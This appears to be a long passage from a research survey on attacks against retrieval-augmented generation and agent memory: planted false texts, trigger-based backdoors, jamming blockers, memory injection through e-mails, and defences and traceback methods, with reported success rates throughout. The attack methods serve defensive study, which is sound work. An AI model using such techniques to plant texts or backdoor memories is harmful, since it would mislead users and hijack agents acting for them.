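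- **Removing duplicates**, which had no effect because the planted texts all differed.
- **Retrieving more texts**, so that clean ones outnumber the planted ones. With 50 retrieved texts and five planted, success on HotpotQA fell to 41% for the black-box attack and 43% for the white-box one.

The last defence worked best, but it makes the model read ten times as much text for every question, and it gets weaker if the attacker plants more texts. It probably helps explain why PoisonedRAG succeeded for only about half of the queries in the AttnTrace tests, where the attacker planted three texts per query.

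### Unknown queries, triggers and single documents

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to pick the question in advance and, in the main experiments, to plant five texts for it. Later attacks relax one of these requirements, usually with some drawback.

Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, assume that the attacker does not know what users will ask, but the attacker does need the retriever's parameters and a general idea of what the database contains. Their attack, LIAR, aims to make a RAG system produce harmful text or mention a chosen brand, even in answer to unrelated questions. The paper's title refers to an incident in which Google's search assistant recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, apparently because it had retrieved a joke from Reddit.

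LIAR's retrieval half worked well on databases that the attacker had not used, with planted texts reaching the model for at least 70% of queries. The half meant to control the model's output depended heavily on the model. On models that the attack was not built for, success on NQ was 58% with Vicuna-13B, 29% with GPT-3.5, 17% with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude 3 Haiku. Much of this is probably because LIAR aims to produce harmful text, so it has to get past a model's safety training. An attack that plants a false date or name does not have to do this.

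In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that needs only one document. The retriever is meant to select it only when the query contains a trigger, such as the name of a company or celebrity. The rest of the query can be anything. In the main tests, the attacker had the parameters of both the retriever and the language model. The attack made four small open models express a hostile opinion of the named subject for 80% to 96% of queries. The models never expressed such opinions without the attack. Attempts to make the models threaten or insult the user succeeded less often, at 28% and 52% in the two tests.

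These figures are based on 25 queries per trigger. Phantom's attack also made models refuse to answer, with success rates of 67% to 100%, but these rates are harder to interpret because two of the four models already refused about half of the same queries with no attack.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried Phantom on ChatRTX, Nvidia's RAG program, without knowing which retriever it used. They got the program to express a hostile opinion and to reveal retrieved e-mails. This is a little surprising, since Zhong and colleagues' passages had not worked across retriever families. Chaudhari's team reported the attack to Nvidia, but did not measure its success rate on ChatRTX.

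BadRAG, from the same year, also relies on triggers and access to the retriever. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, a one-text attack with the same aim as PoisonedRAG. Its two versions, AS and AK, succeeded on 85% to 97% of NQ queries across four GPT models, compared with 52% to 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG with a single text.

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker must know | Reported success |
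| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | A chosen answer to a chosen query | The query | 88–97% on NQ with five texts |
| CorruptRAG | The same, with one text | The query | 85–97% on NQ |
| LIAR | Harmful or promotional text for any query | The retriever and the kind of database | 3–58% on NQ, on models it was not built for |
| Phantom | A hostile opinion, a refusal or leaked text after a trigger | The retriever and the model in the main tests | 80–96% for hostile opinions |
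| BadRAG | Attacker-chosen output after a trigger | The retriever | 35% on NQ for refusals, in a later rerun |

The researchers behind these attacks chose their own queries, models and definitions of success, so the last column is not a ranking.

### Reruns under common conditions

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on *Who Taught the Lie?*, ran 13 attacks in one system. They used 100 target queries for each type of attack, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and five retrieved texts. A language model judged the answers instead of a string search.

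Black-box PoisonedRAG reached 62% on NQ, well below the 97% in the original study, and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the change of model. The original default, PaLM 2, is no longer available. CorruptRAG's two versions did better on NQ, at 88% and 89%.

A plain prompt injection adapted for retrieval did even better, at 94%. Prompt injection also beat black-box PoisonedRAG on all four GPT models in the CorruptRAG tests. In the original PoisonedRAG study, however, it did much worse than PoisonedRAG, at 62%. One explanation is that newer models follow instructions better, including planted ones, but differences in the set-ups may also contribute.

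The trigger attacks succeeded less often. BadRAG worked for 35% of NQ queries and almost none on some other datasets. Phantom failed every time on all five original datasets, because the retriever never selected its document. Zhang and colleagues say they reproduced both attacks faithfully. Phantom's success rate on NQ rose from 0% to 30% when the system reworded the queries first, even though rewording is meant as a defence. This suggests the attack is sensitive to phrasing, and a failed rerun does not prove that the original result was wrong.

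The benchmark's most important result concerns the database. Zhang and colleagues expanded each of the five datasets by adding further correct texts on the target questions, in a medium and a large version. Here are the success rates on NQ:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 5% |
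| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original NQ database, most questions have only about one correct text among the top five results, so planted texts can easily fill the other places. In the expanded versions, correct texts can fill those places too, and they contradict any planted text that is retrieved. The expansions are artificial, but widely reported facts probably do have this protection in real databases. A question about a small company or a new product may have one correct page or none, so the original figures are a better guide for such questions.

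### Filters, voting and rerankers

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded against each defence on the original NQ database.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Prompt injection, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Rewording the query | 62% | 93% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% |
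| Filter on the size of text vectors | 61% | 94% | 89% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The two filters had essentially no effect. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which change how the model handles retrieved texts, more than halved the success of the prompt injection but barely affected PoisonedRAG. This would be expected if a model can learn to ignore a stray instruction more easily than it can recognise a false statement.

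RobustRAG, which combines answers from separate texts, halved the attack's success rate in the PoisonedRAG test, even though nearly all of the retrieved texts were malicious and a majority vote should have favoured the attacker. But it answered only 43% of the questions correctly, so it was not very useful under this attack.

TrustRAG combines filtering with changes to how the system produces its answer. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the system answered 68% of the questions correctly with TrustRAG, compared with 27% when undefended. Zhang and colleagues still consider its protection limited. None of these attacks was designed to defeat TrustRAG, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

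A reranker, an ordinary component of many commercial systems, can also act as a defence. This second model reads the query together with each candidate text and keeps the best few texts. It compares them more closely than the retriever, which encodes the query and the text separately. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers only on data without attacks. They also cancelled out the advantage that planted texts gain from artificially matching the query. They then tested existing attacks on 500 NQ questions, with Llama3-8B as the language model.

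| Attack | No reranker | With a reranker (MiniLM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% |
| Plain false passages | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker almost eliminated the prompt injection but reduced the effect of plain false passages by only about a quarter. Yang and colleagues explain that a reranker can detect incoherent passages, such as those where an attacker has inserted material to attract the retriever, but can't detect that a coherent passage is wrong. With the reranker in place, three of the attacks end up between 27% and 35%, which may be roughly what false but well-written text achieves without any tricks.

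Yang and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack against the reranker and report that it is highly effective, even with one planted document. The figures in the table therefore show how older attacks perform on a realistic system, but do not measure how safe such a system is.

### Stronger models and larger contexts

In the original study, GPT-4 was no safer than much smaller models. In the single-text experiments, the stronger model was slightly safer in one pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52% of NQ queries on GPT-4o and 69% on GPT-4o-mini, and CorruptRAG-AK succeeded for 85% and 95%, respectively.

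Zhang and colleagues compared ten models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude from late 2024 and early 2025. All were substantially vulnerable on the original NQ database, but Claude was much more resistant than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. This suggests that a model doesn't have to accept whatever it retrieves, and that general ability is not the deciding factor, since the other companies' models were similarly capable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show how current ones would perform.

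If every retrieved text makes the same false claim about something that happened after a model's training, even a very capable model has no evidence against it. At best, it can detect that the sources look poor or that the claim is implausible, and decline to answer.

The evidence on larger contexts is mixed. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. In the benchmark, most attacks on the original NQ database stayed highly effective however many texts the system retrieved, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant and did not contain the right answer. On the expanded databases, retrieving more texts brought in both more planted texts and more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. The exceptions were the two CorruptRAG attacks on the medium-sized expansion. A larger context seems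 to help against attacks mainly when it contains more correct information.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

A real attacker does not know exactly what users will ask, but exact wording matters little for PoisonedRAG, which still succeeded for 79% to 93% of reworded queries in the black-box tests. An attacker could also guess many valuable questions, such as which product in some category is best.

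Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks were less effective against a conversational system that rewrites each question in light of the dialogue so far, because the planted texts no longer matched the rewritten question. FLARE, a system that retrieves texts only when it needs them, was also robust because it often skipped the search.

LIAR and Phantom don't require the attacker to know the query, but they do require access to the retriever. Corpus poisoning requires even more, since *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assumed a complete training set of queries. So far, the attacker has had to know either roughly what people will ask or how the system searches. Operators who keep their retriever private remove only the second option.

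A second objection is that attackers may struggle to get write access, since companies control who can edit their files and volunteers remove vandalism from Wikipedia. The usual reply is that an attacker needs very little text, and only one document with CorruptRAG or Phantom. Chaudhari and colleagues add that a program like ChatRTX searches the user's own files, where an attacker can place a document by sending an e-mail attachment.

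They suggest stricter access controls and records of where each document came from, but both would shrink the database and make the system less useful. Neither side has much evidence about how long a planted text survives. The experiments use fixed databases, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real ones change continuously. Most also assume one attacker, but *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests rival attackers who together promote up to eight wrong answers per question.

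Critics can also object that the tests use questions with short factual answers, while people often ask for explanations or advice. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because they are easy to score. They also tried a fact-checking task, in which the model had to judge whether the retrieved texts supported a claim, and the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of claims. The hostile opinions in Phantom are less like short factual answers, and *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to shift the opinions that a RAG system expresses across a whole topic.

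Longer answers are harder to score. Chaudhari and colleagues had to read the outputs themselves to decide which ones contained threats or insults. A slanted summary would be even harder to judge, because it may not contain a single false sentence.

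## Experiments with planted texts that block answers or wait for a trigger

Some attackers only need to stop a system from answering, which is called jamming. A restaurant owner may want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, and a person with a criminal record may want a search assistant to report nothing about it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that a single planted document, which they call a blocker, is enough to jam a system.

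### Why a refusal looks innocent

A false answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, is easier for a user to check than a reply that the documents don't contain the answer, which makes no specific claim to look up. Models also decline questions when nobody is attacking them. In the jamming tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the series *Sex and the City* takes place, even with a clean database, because the question set off a filter for sexual content. An operator who sees another refusal has little reason to suspect an attack, so a traceback investigation may never start.

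Refusals are also hard to count automatically. Asked how many seasons a television series had, one jammed model produced a long apology that mentioned the series, its production and its release. This reply scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the model's normal answer, but only 0.34 to the refusal the attack was meant to produce. Shafran and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the question, and searched for the phrase "I don't know". They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, with the clean database and stopped answering once the blocker was added.

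### One blocker among four clean documents

Shafran and colleagues tried to make the model refuse in three ways. Two of them, the "insufficient information" and "correctness" variants, also appear in the traceback tests. In the third, the model claims that answering would be unsafe.

Shafran and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They took 100 questions from each of NQ and MS-MARCO and had the system retrieve five documents per question, so the blocker usually appeared with four clean documents. The retriever selected the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never selected it for any other question.

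They made each blocker by writing a plain instruction to refuse, having another language model write a passage, or running an automated search that needs only the system's replies. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models on NQ, with Contriever as the retriever.

| How the blocker was written | Insufficient information | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instruction | 73–87% | 22–61% |
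| Automated search | 34–67% | 35–67% |
| Another language model | 20–53% | 8–39% |

The instruction worked much better when the refusal was a claimed lack of information, possibly because the system's own prompt already instructed the model to say "I don't know" when it could not answer. Blockers from the automated search, which contain no instruction, worked about equally well with either refusal.

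Wang and colleagues used plain instructions for jamming in the TracLLM paper, so their results provide little evidence about how easily an investigator could find a text that blocks answers without containing instructions.

Blockers from the automated search mostly failed on models they were not made for. They jammed at most 19% of questions on the other small models and at most 13% on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly against three models, the blockers jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to rank these models, which are all now old.

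Shafran and colleagues also argue that safety training can make jamming easier, because a model that readily declines risky questions is easier to push into declining harmless ones. Of three small models, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, and was the easiest to jam. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and another benchmark sometimes rated Llama-2-7B as less safe than the others.

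### Defences against jamming

A perplexity filter, which had done little against PoisonedRAG, easily separated the search-generated blockers from clean documents. The blockers had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for the clean documents. But the filter would probably miss the plain instructions, because they read like normal sentences.

Rewording the question reduced jamming to between 2% and 16%, depending on the model and the type of refusal. When there was no attack, rewording made the system lose an answer it would otherwise have given in 5% to 14% of cases and gain one in 6% to 10%. In one case the rewording tool translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model then explained Passover. Retrieving ten documents instead of five helped less, lowering the attack's success rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

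StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train models to resist prompt injection, gave different results. For the "insufficient information" refusal on Mistral, StruQ cut the success rate of the plain instruction from 70% to 20%, but the rate for blockers made by search rose from 35% to 50%. SecAlign reduced these rates to 0% and 5%. The tests used only 20 questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points. Still, the StruQ result suggests that jamming may remain a problem even when a model ignores stray instructions.

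### A backdoor in an agent's memory

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers traditionally create one by tampering with a model's training data. The model then passes ordinary tests, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) created backdoors without any training. Many agents keep records of past tasks, each containing a request and the agent's response to it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves records of similar requests and uses them as worked examples. An attacker can plant records that pair a request containing a trigger with a harmful action. If a later request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted records and tends to imitate them.

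The attacker has two goals. Let $q$ be a query, $x_t$ the trigger, and $q \oplus x_t$ the query with the trigger inserted. $D$ is the clean memory and $\Gamma$ the set of planted records. The attacker wants both of these probabilities to be high:

$$\Pr_q\big[\mathrm{Agent}(q \oplus x_t;\ D \cup \Gamma) = a_m\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_q\big[\mathrm{Agent}(q;\ D \cup \Gamma) = a_b\big]$$

Here $a_m$ is the harmful action and $a_b$ is the proper action for the query. The second probability keeps the backdoor hidden. Chen and colleagues choose a trigger that moves any query containing it into an otherwise empty region of the retriever's vector space, where the planted records are the query's nearest neighbours. Ordinary queries stay close to ordinary records, so they almost never retrieve the planted ones.

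The experiments covered three agents: Agent-Driver, which plans a car's movements; ReAct, which answers questions requiring several steps of reasoning; and EHRAgent, which works with health records. Each ran with two language models and two types of retriever, and the table shows the range over these four combinations. "Retrieved" is the share of triggered queries for which every retrieved record was a planted one, and "final effect" is the share that ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision.

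| Agent | Records in memory | Planted | Retrieved | Final effect | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 78–84% | 55–60% | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 58–67% | 59–73% | −4.0 to 0 |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | 97–100% | 54–69% | −0.1 to +3.3 |

The paper's abstract claims an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. The 80% figure matches the average for retrieval, 81%, but the final effect occurred for 63% of triggered queries. The 0.1% figure doesn't hold for EHRAgent, where two planted records among 700 are almost 0.3%. EHRAgent normally starts with four records, and Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory because nearly every attack they tried succeeded against so few.

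Even the 63% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one combination under a rival attack, ReAct retrieved nothing but planted records for 1.2% of queries, and those records never produced the target action, yet the final effect still occurred 45% of the time. With no attack, that agent answered only 51% of questions correctly, so some wrong answers would have counted as successful attacks whatever the attacker did.

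The result for normal accuracy is more convincing. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.74 points, so an operator who tested the agent on everyday requests would have noticed almost nothing. Chen and colleagues tried two defences, a perplexity filter and rewording the whole query, and both were weak. With either one in place, the final effect still occurred for 47% to 50% of triggered queries on Agent-Driver and 61% to 62% on ReAct.

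### Five triggers for one attack

The five attacks on EHRAgent in the traceback tables are all versions of AgentPoison. The rows labelled GCG, CPA, AutoDAN and BadChain come from a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who adapted these four existing methods to choose the trigger. CPA is the corpus poisoning attack by Zhong and colleagues.

In the original experiment, these methods differed mainly in how reliably they got the planted records retrieved. With GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, EHRAgent retrieved only planted records for 99% of queries containing AgentPoison's trigger, 97% with CPA's, 84% with AutoDAN's, 11% with BadChain's and 9% with GCG's.

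Most of that difference disappears in the traceback tests. In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues gave the model 50 records from the memory as context and planted three malicious ones. A weak trigger matters much less with so many records in the context, which probably explains why GCG's trigger, the worst of the five at retrieval, succeeded for 91% of queries there, almost as often as AgentPoison's at 93%.

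Good results on all five rows therefore show that a traceback method can find one kind of planted record in one agent's memory under five different triggers. This is useful evidence about how the method handles a change of trigger, but the five rows are much closer to a single test than to five separate ones.

### Who can write to the memory?

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add records to the memory directly. They argue that this is realistic when an outside company hosts the memory or when an agent relies on an unverified source such as Wikipedia. The trigger also has to appear in the query. This is easy if the attacker is using the agent, but hard if the victim is, because the victim has no reason to type an odd phrase. Phantom avoids this problem because its triggers are names that people type anyway.

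Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object to both assumptions. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker sends queries that get the agent to write misleading reasoning into its records, such as steps linking one patient's number to another patient's data. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records, follows their example and looks up the other patient instead.

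Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended record, and these records misled the agent on 76.8% of later queries about the victim. The second rate varied widely between tasks, with 57% for swapped patients in one hospital database and 99% for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o.

Genuine records sometimes weakened the attack. As the number of other users' queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on the patient task but stayed above 80% on a medication task and a shopping task. Dong and colleagues suggest that the patient queries were so short and alike that the agent often retrieved harmless records instead.

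They also asked GPT-4o to screen queries. A prompt written for this trick caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on the patient task but none of the 135 on shopping. A general prompt caught 53 on shopping and 123 on the patient task, where it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

MINJA also makes the strong assumption that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call the attackers in both AgentPoison and MINJA impractical for this reason. They also criticise Zombie Agents, an attack through web pages, because it requires the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

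In Torres and colleagues' GhostWriter attack, the attacker only sends e-mails and calendar invitations to someone whose assistant reads them. One message might falsely announce that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address and weeks later sends the attacker mail meant for that colleague. Torres and colleagues tested the attack in 16 scenarios, on five agents with four language models. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

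These agents had memories of only five simulated working days, and Torres and colleagues tested each planted message with a request chosen to match it. They also designed a defence that checks each memory's source and content before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. They report that the defence greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

### Agents that remember too readily

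How an agent decides what to remember makes a large difference. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise reject the assumption that the attacker can access memory directly. They built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in which the attacker controls only outside material, such as web pages and e-mails. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

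The attacks planted a malicious entry in memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Planted entries influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that make an agent better at long tasks also make it easier to poison.

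The difference was greatest for false statements written as ordinary facts, such as an invented office policy. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and HERMES saved 65%. Detectors built for prompt injection also often missed texts that contained no explicit command. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the more conspicuous attacks but only 43% of the inconspicuous ones, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Part of the benchmark gives the model the malicious text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so success rates in real use could differ.

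### What happens to a planted record over time

Most of these studies check a planted record once or twice. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one through sequences of up to 60 sessions. They criticise earlier work for using fixed collections of texts or making strong assumptions about how the attacker inserts the malicious text. In their tests, the attacker adds text to a single tool result, such as an e-mail the agent reads, and does nothing more while the agent carries on with other tasks and updates its memory.

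The table covers five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna. The first three result columns show results for a basic malicious text, and the fourth for a text tuned to each memory system. In the last column, the agent already had about 48 harmless conversations in memory and worked across several kinds of task.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, long history |
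| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

How often a system stores malicious texts is a poor guide to how often they cause harm. Graphiti stored nearly every malicious text but often failed to return it, because it retrieves short facts extracted from its records, and the extraction could omit the malicious part. When a system retrieved the basic text, the agent acted on it in fewer than a quarter of those sessions.

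A long harmless history weakened the attack further. The mixture of tasks explains part of the drop in the last column, but when Yang and colleagues ran the same mixture without the history, every system retrieved the malicious text more often. For Letta, the retrieval rate was 56% without the history and 8% with it.

These figures are much lower than GhostWriter's 60%, but they measure something different. Torres and colleagues asked for the one thing the planted message was about, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to it. A low rate per task can also add up. With the long history, the attack affected 5% of later tasks on Memora but succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

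The malicious text also spread to other records. An agent that retrieves and acts on it may write a new record of what it did, and that record can include the instruction. With the tuned text on A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any malicious content got at least some of it from records the system had written or changed after the original attack. An investigator who deletes only the original record could leave working copies behind. The traceback tests on EHRAgent, which plant three known records, don't measure whether a method would find such copies.

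## How a traceback experiment is set up and scored

A traceback experiment starts after an attack has succeeded. The traceback method receives only the question, the context and the bad answer, and has to pick out the planted texts.

### One test from start to finish

Wang and colleagues built the standard prompt injection test for the TracLLM paper and reused it for AttnTrace. For a question about a long document, it runs as follows:

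1. GPT-3.5 writes a wrong answer to the question, which becomes the target answer.
2. The researchers write an instruction to give that answer and insert copies of it at random places in the document, usually three or five.
3. They cut the document into passages of 100 words. A passage counts as malicious if it contains any part of a planted instruction.
4. The model answers the question from the document. If the output contains the target answer, the attack has worked.
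5. The traceback method scores each passage for its contribution to that output, and the researchers flag the $N$ passages with the highest scores, normally five.
6. They compare the flagged passages with the malicious ones.
7. They remove the flagged passages and ask the model again.

The fourth step excludes failed attacks because they leave no bad output to trace. A real investigation would also start only from successful attacks, but excluding the failures shrinks the sample. In the AttnTrace tests, one of the two jamming attacks worked for only 32% of queries. If that test used the usual 100 queries, its perfect recall was measured on only about 32 outputs.

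Wang and colleagues made the open models always choose the most probable next token, so that a wrong answer would not disappear by chance. They also told the model to answer only from the context, which probably makes attacks succeed more often than if the model could fall back on its own knowledge.

### The two standard settings

| Attack | Dataset | Task | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | MuSiQue | Questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs | A document of 11,214 words on average |
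| | NarrativeQA | Questions about a long story | A document of 18,409 words on average |
| | QMSum | Summaries of part of a meeting, in reply to a question | A transcript of 10,614 words on average |
| Knowledge corruption | NQ | Factual questions | 50 retrieved texts |
| | HotpotQA | Questions that require several steps | 50 retrieved texts |
| | MS-MARCO | Questions about web pages | 50 retrieved texts |

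The three document datasets come from LongBench, a collection of tests for models that read long inputs. LongBench has 200 documents for each dataset, and Wang and colleagues used the first 100 of each to save computing time. Splitting the documents gives roughly 110 passages per document for MuSiQue and QMSum and roughly 180 for NarrativeQA.

The knowledge corruption experiments used the 100 target queries and target answers that Zou and colleagues had published for each database. Each retrieved text is short, so it counts as one unit.

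Flagging five of 50 retrieved texts at random would find 10% of the malicious ones on average, and flagging five of 110 passages would find about 4.5%. The weakest method in both papers measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. It found 4% of the malicious passages on MuSiQue, no better than chance.

### Precision, recall and cost

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of malicious texts in the context and $\Omega$ the set of texts that the method flags. Then

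$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Omega|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

where the bars count the texts in a set. Low precision means that the operator has to look through many innocent texts or deletes them by mistake. Low recall means that some of the attacker's text remains. Both papers average the two figures over all the outputs they trace.

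Only texts in the context are scored. Failing to trace a planted text that the retriever did not select for this query does not lower recall, even though the text is still in the database and might mislead the system later.

Computation time is the average number of seconds a method takes to trace one output on Nvidia A100 chips. It ranged from about one second to more than 17 minutes. Some methods become more accurate if they run longer, so in the TracLLM tests Wang and colleagues set the main slow comparison methods to run for about as long as their own.

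### Why 0.60 can be a perfect score

Suppose the context contains $m$ malicious texts and the method always flags $N$. Even a flawless method can only reach

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\min(m, N)}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{recall} \le \frac{\min(m, N)}{m}$$

With three planted texts and $N = 5$, a method can do no better than flag all three and two clean texts, which gives a precision of 3/5, or 0.60, and a recall of 1.0. Wang and colleagues report these figures for AttnTrace on both jamming attacks, so it made no avoidable mistakes there.

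The number of planted texts can therefore affect precision more than the quality of the method does. In the knowledge corruption tests, TracLLM's average precision was 0.18 with one planted text, 0.53 with three and 0.82 with five. Its recall, the share of malicious texts it found, fell from 0.92 to 0.83 over the same range.

Prompt injection seems to break the ceiling. With three copies of the Base Attack, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.69. This is possible because an instruction that starts near the end of one passage runs on into the next, which makes both passages malicious. The scores are enough to estimate how many malicious passages there were. A method that flags $N$ passages gets about $N \times \text{precision}$ of them right, and dividing by recall gives the total:

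$$m \approx \frac{N \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the three copies, this gives 5 × 0.69 / 0.93, or about 3.7 malicious passages. With five copies on MuSiQue, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81, which gives about 6.1. These are estimates because the published scores are averages, but both imply that each instruction touches about 1.2 passages. This is expected when a text a little over 20 words long is placed at random in a document cut every 100 words. With about six malicious passages and only five flags, recall cannot go much above 0.82, so 0.81 is close to the maximum.

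Longer malicious texts cross more passage boundaries. The Combined Attack adds other text to the same instruction. AttnTrace had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.92 on this attack, which implies about 4.1 malicious passages. The higher precision does not mean the attack is easier to trace than the Base Attack.

The AttnTrace paper reports a precision of 0.65 on NQ for outputs from the model Qwen-2.5-7B, which is above the ceiling. Each retrieved text counts as one unit, so three planted texts can give a precision of at most 0.60. Almost every figure in that table row matches the same model's results for prompt injection, so the 0.65 is probably a copying error.

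### Success rates before and after removal

Precision and recall measure whether a method finds the planted texts, not whether those texts caused the bad answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the attack success rate with no malicious texts, with the malicious texts in place, and after removing the $N$ texts the method flagged. The table gives TracLLM's results with three planted texts and $N = 5$.

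| Dataset | No attack | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

The baseline for the last column is the first column, because the model gives the target answer to some queries even without an attack. On HotpotQA it does so for 17% of queries, so the 19% left after removal, though the highest in the column, means that removal undid nearly all of the attack's effect. Removal worked least well on MS-MARCO, where the attack raised the rate by 30 percentage points and removal lowered it by 23.

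A method can achieve a low rate after removal by deleting too much. One that flagged the entire context would presumably do very well, because the model would have nothing left to repeat. The rate therefore needs to be read together with precision. It also shows only whether the model has stopped giving one particular wrong answer, not whether it now answers correctly.

The attack success rate after removal can also hide missed texts, because a malicious instruction often fails once part of it is gone. In a TracLLM test that used single sentences as units, the method found only 54% of the malicious sentences, yet removing the sentences it flagged cut the success rate from 77% to 1%.

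In these tests, the researchers remove texts from one context and leave the database unchanged. If an operator deleted texts from a live system, the retriever would replace them with the next-best matches, some of which could also be malicious.

### What the wrong answer gives away

In these tests, a traceback method always receives an output already known to be bad. This output is usually a short phrase that the malicious texts contain word for word, so an ordinary text search might find many of them. The method in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) starts with such a search. It masks the bad answer where it first appears in the retrieved texts, runs the model again, and tries slower techniques only if the bad answer persists. Neither the TracLLM nor the AttnTrace paper reports how well a plain text search would do. The closest comparison ranked passages by how similar their meaning was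 to the output. On MuSiQue, it reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 for TracLLM.

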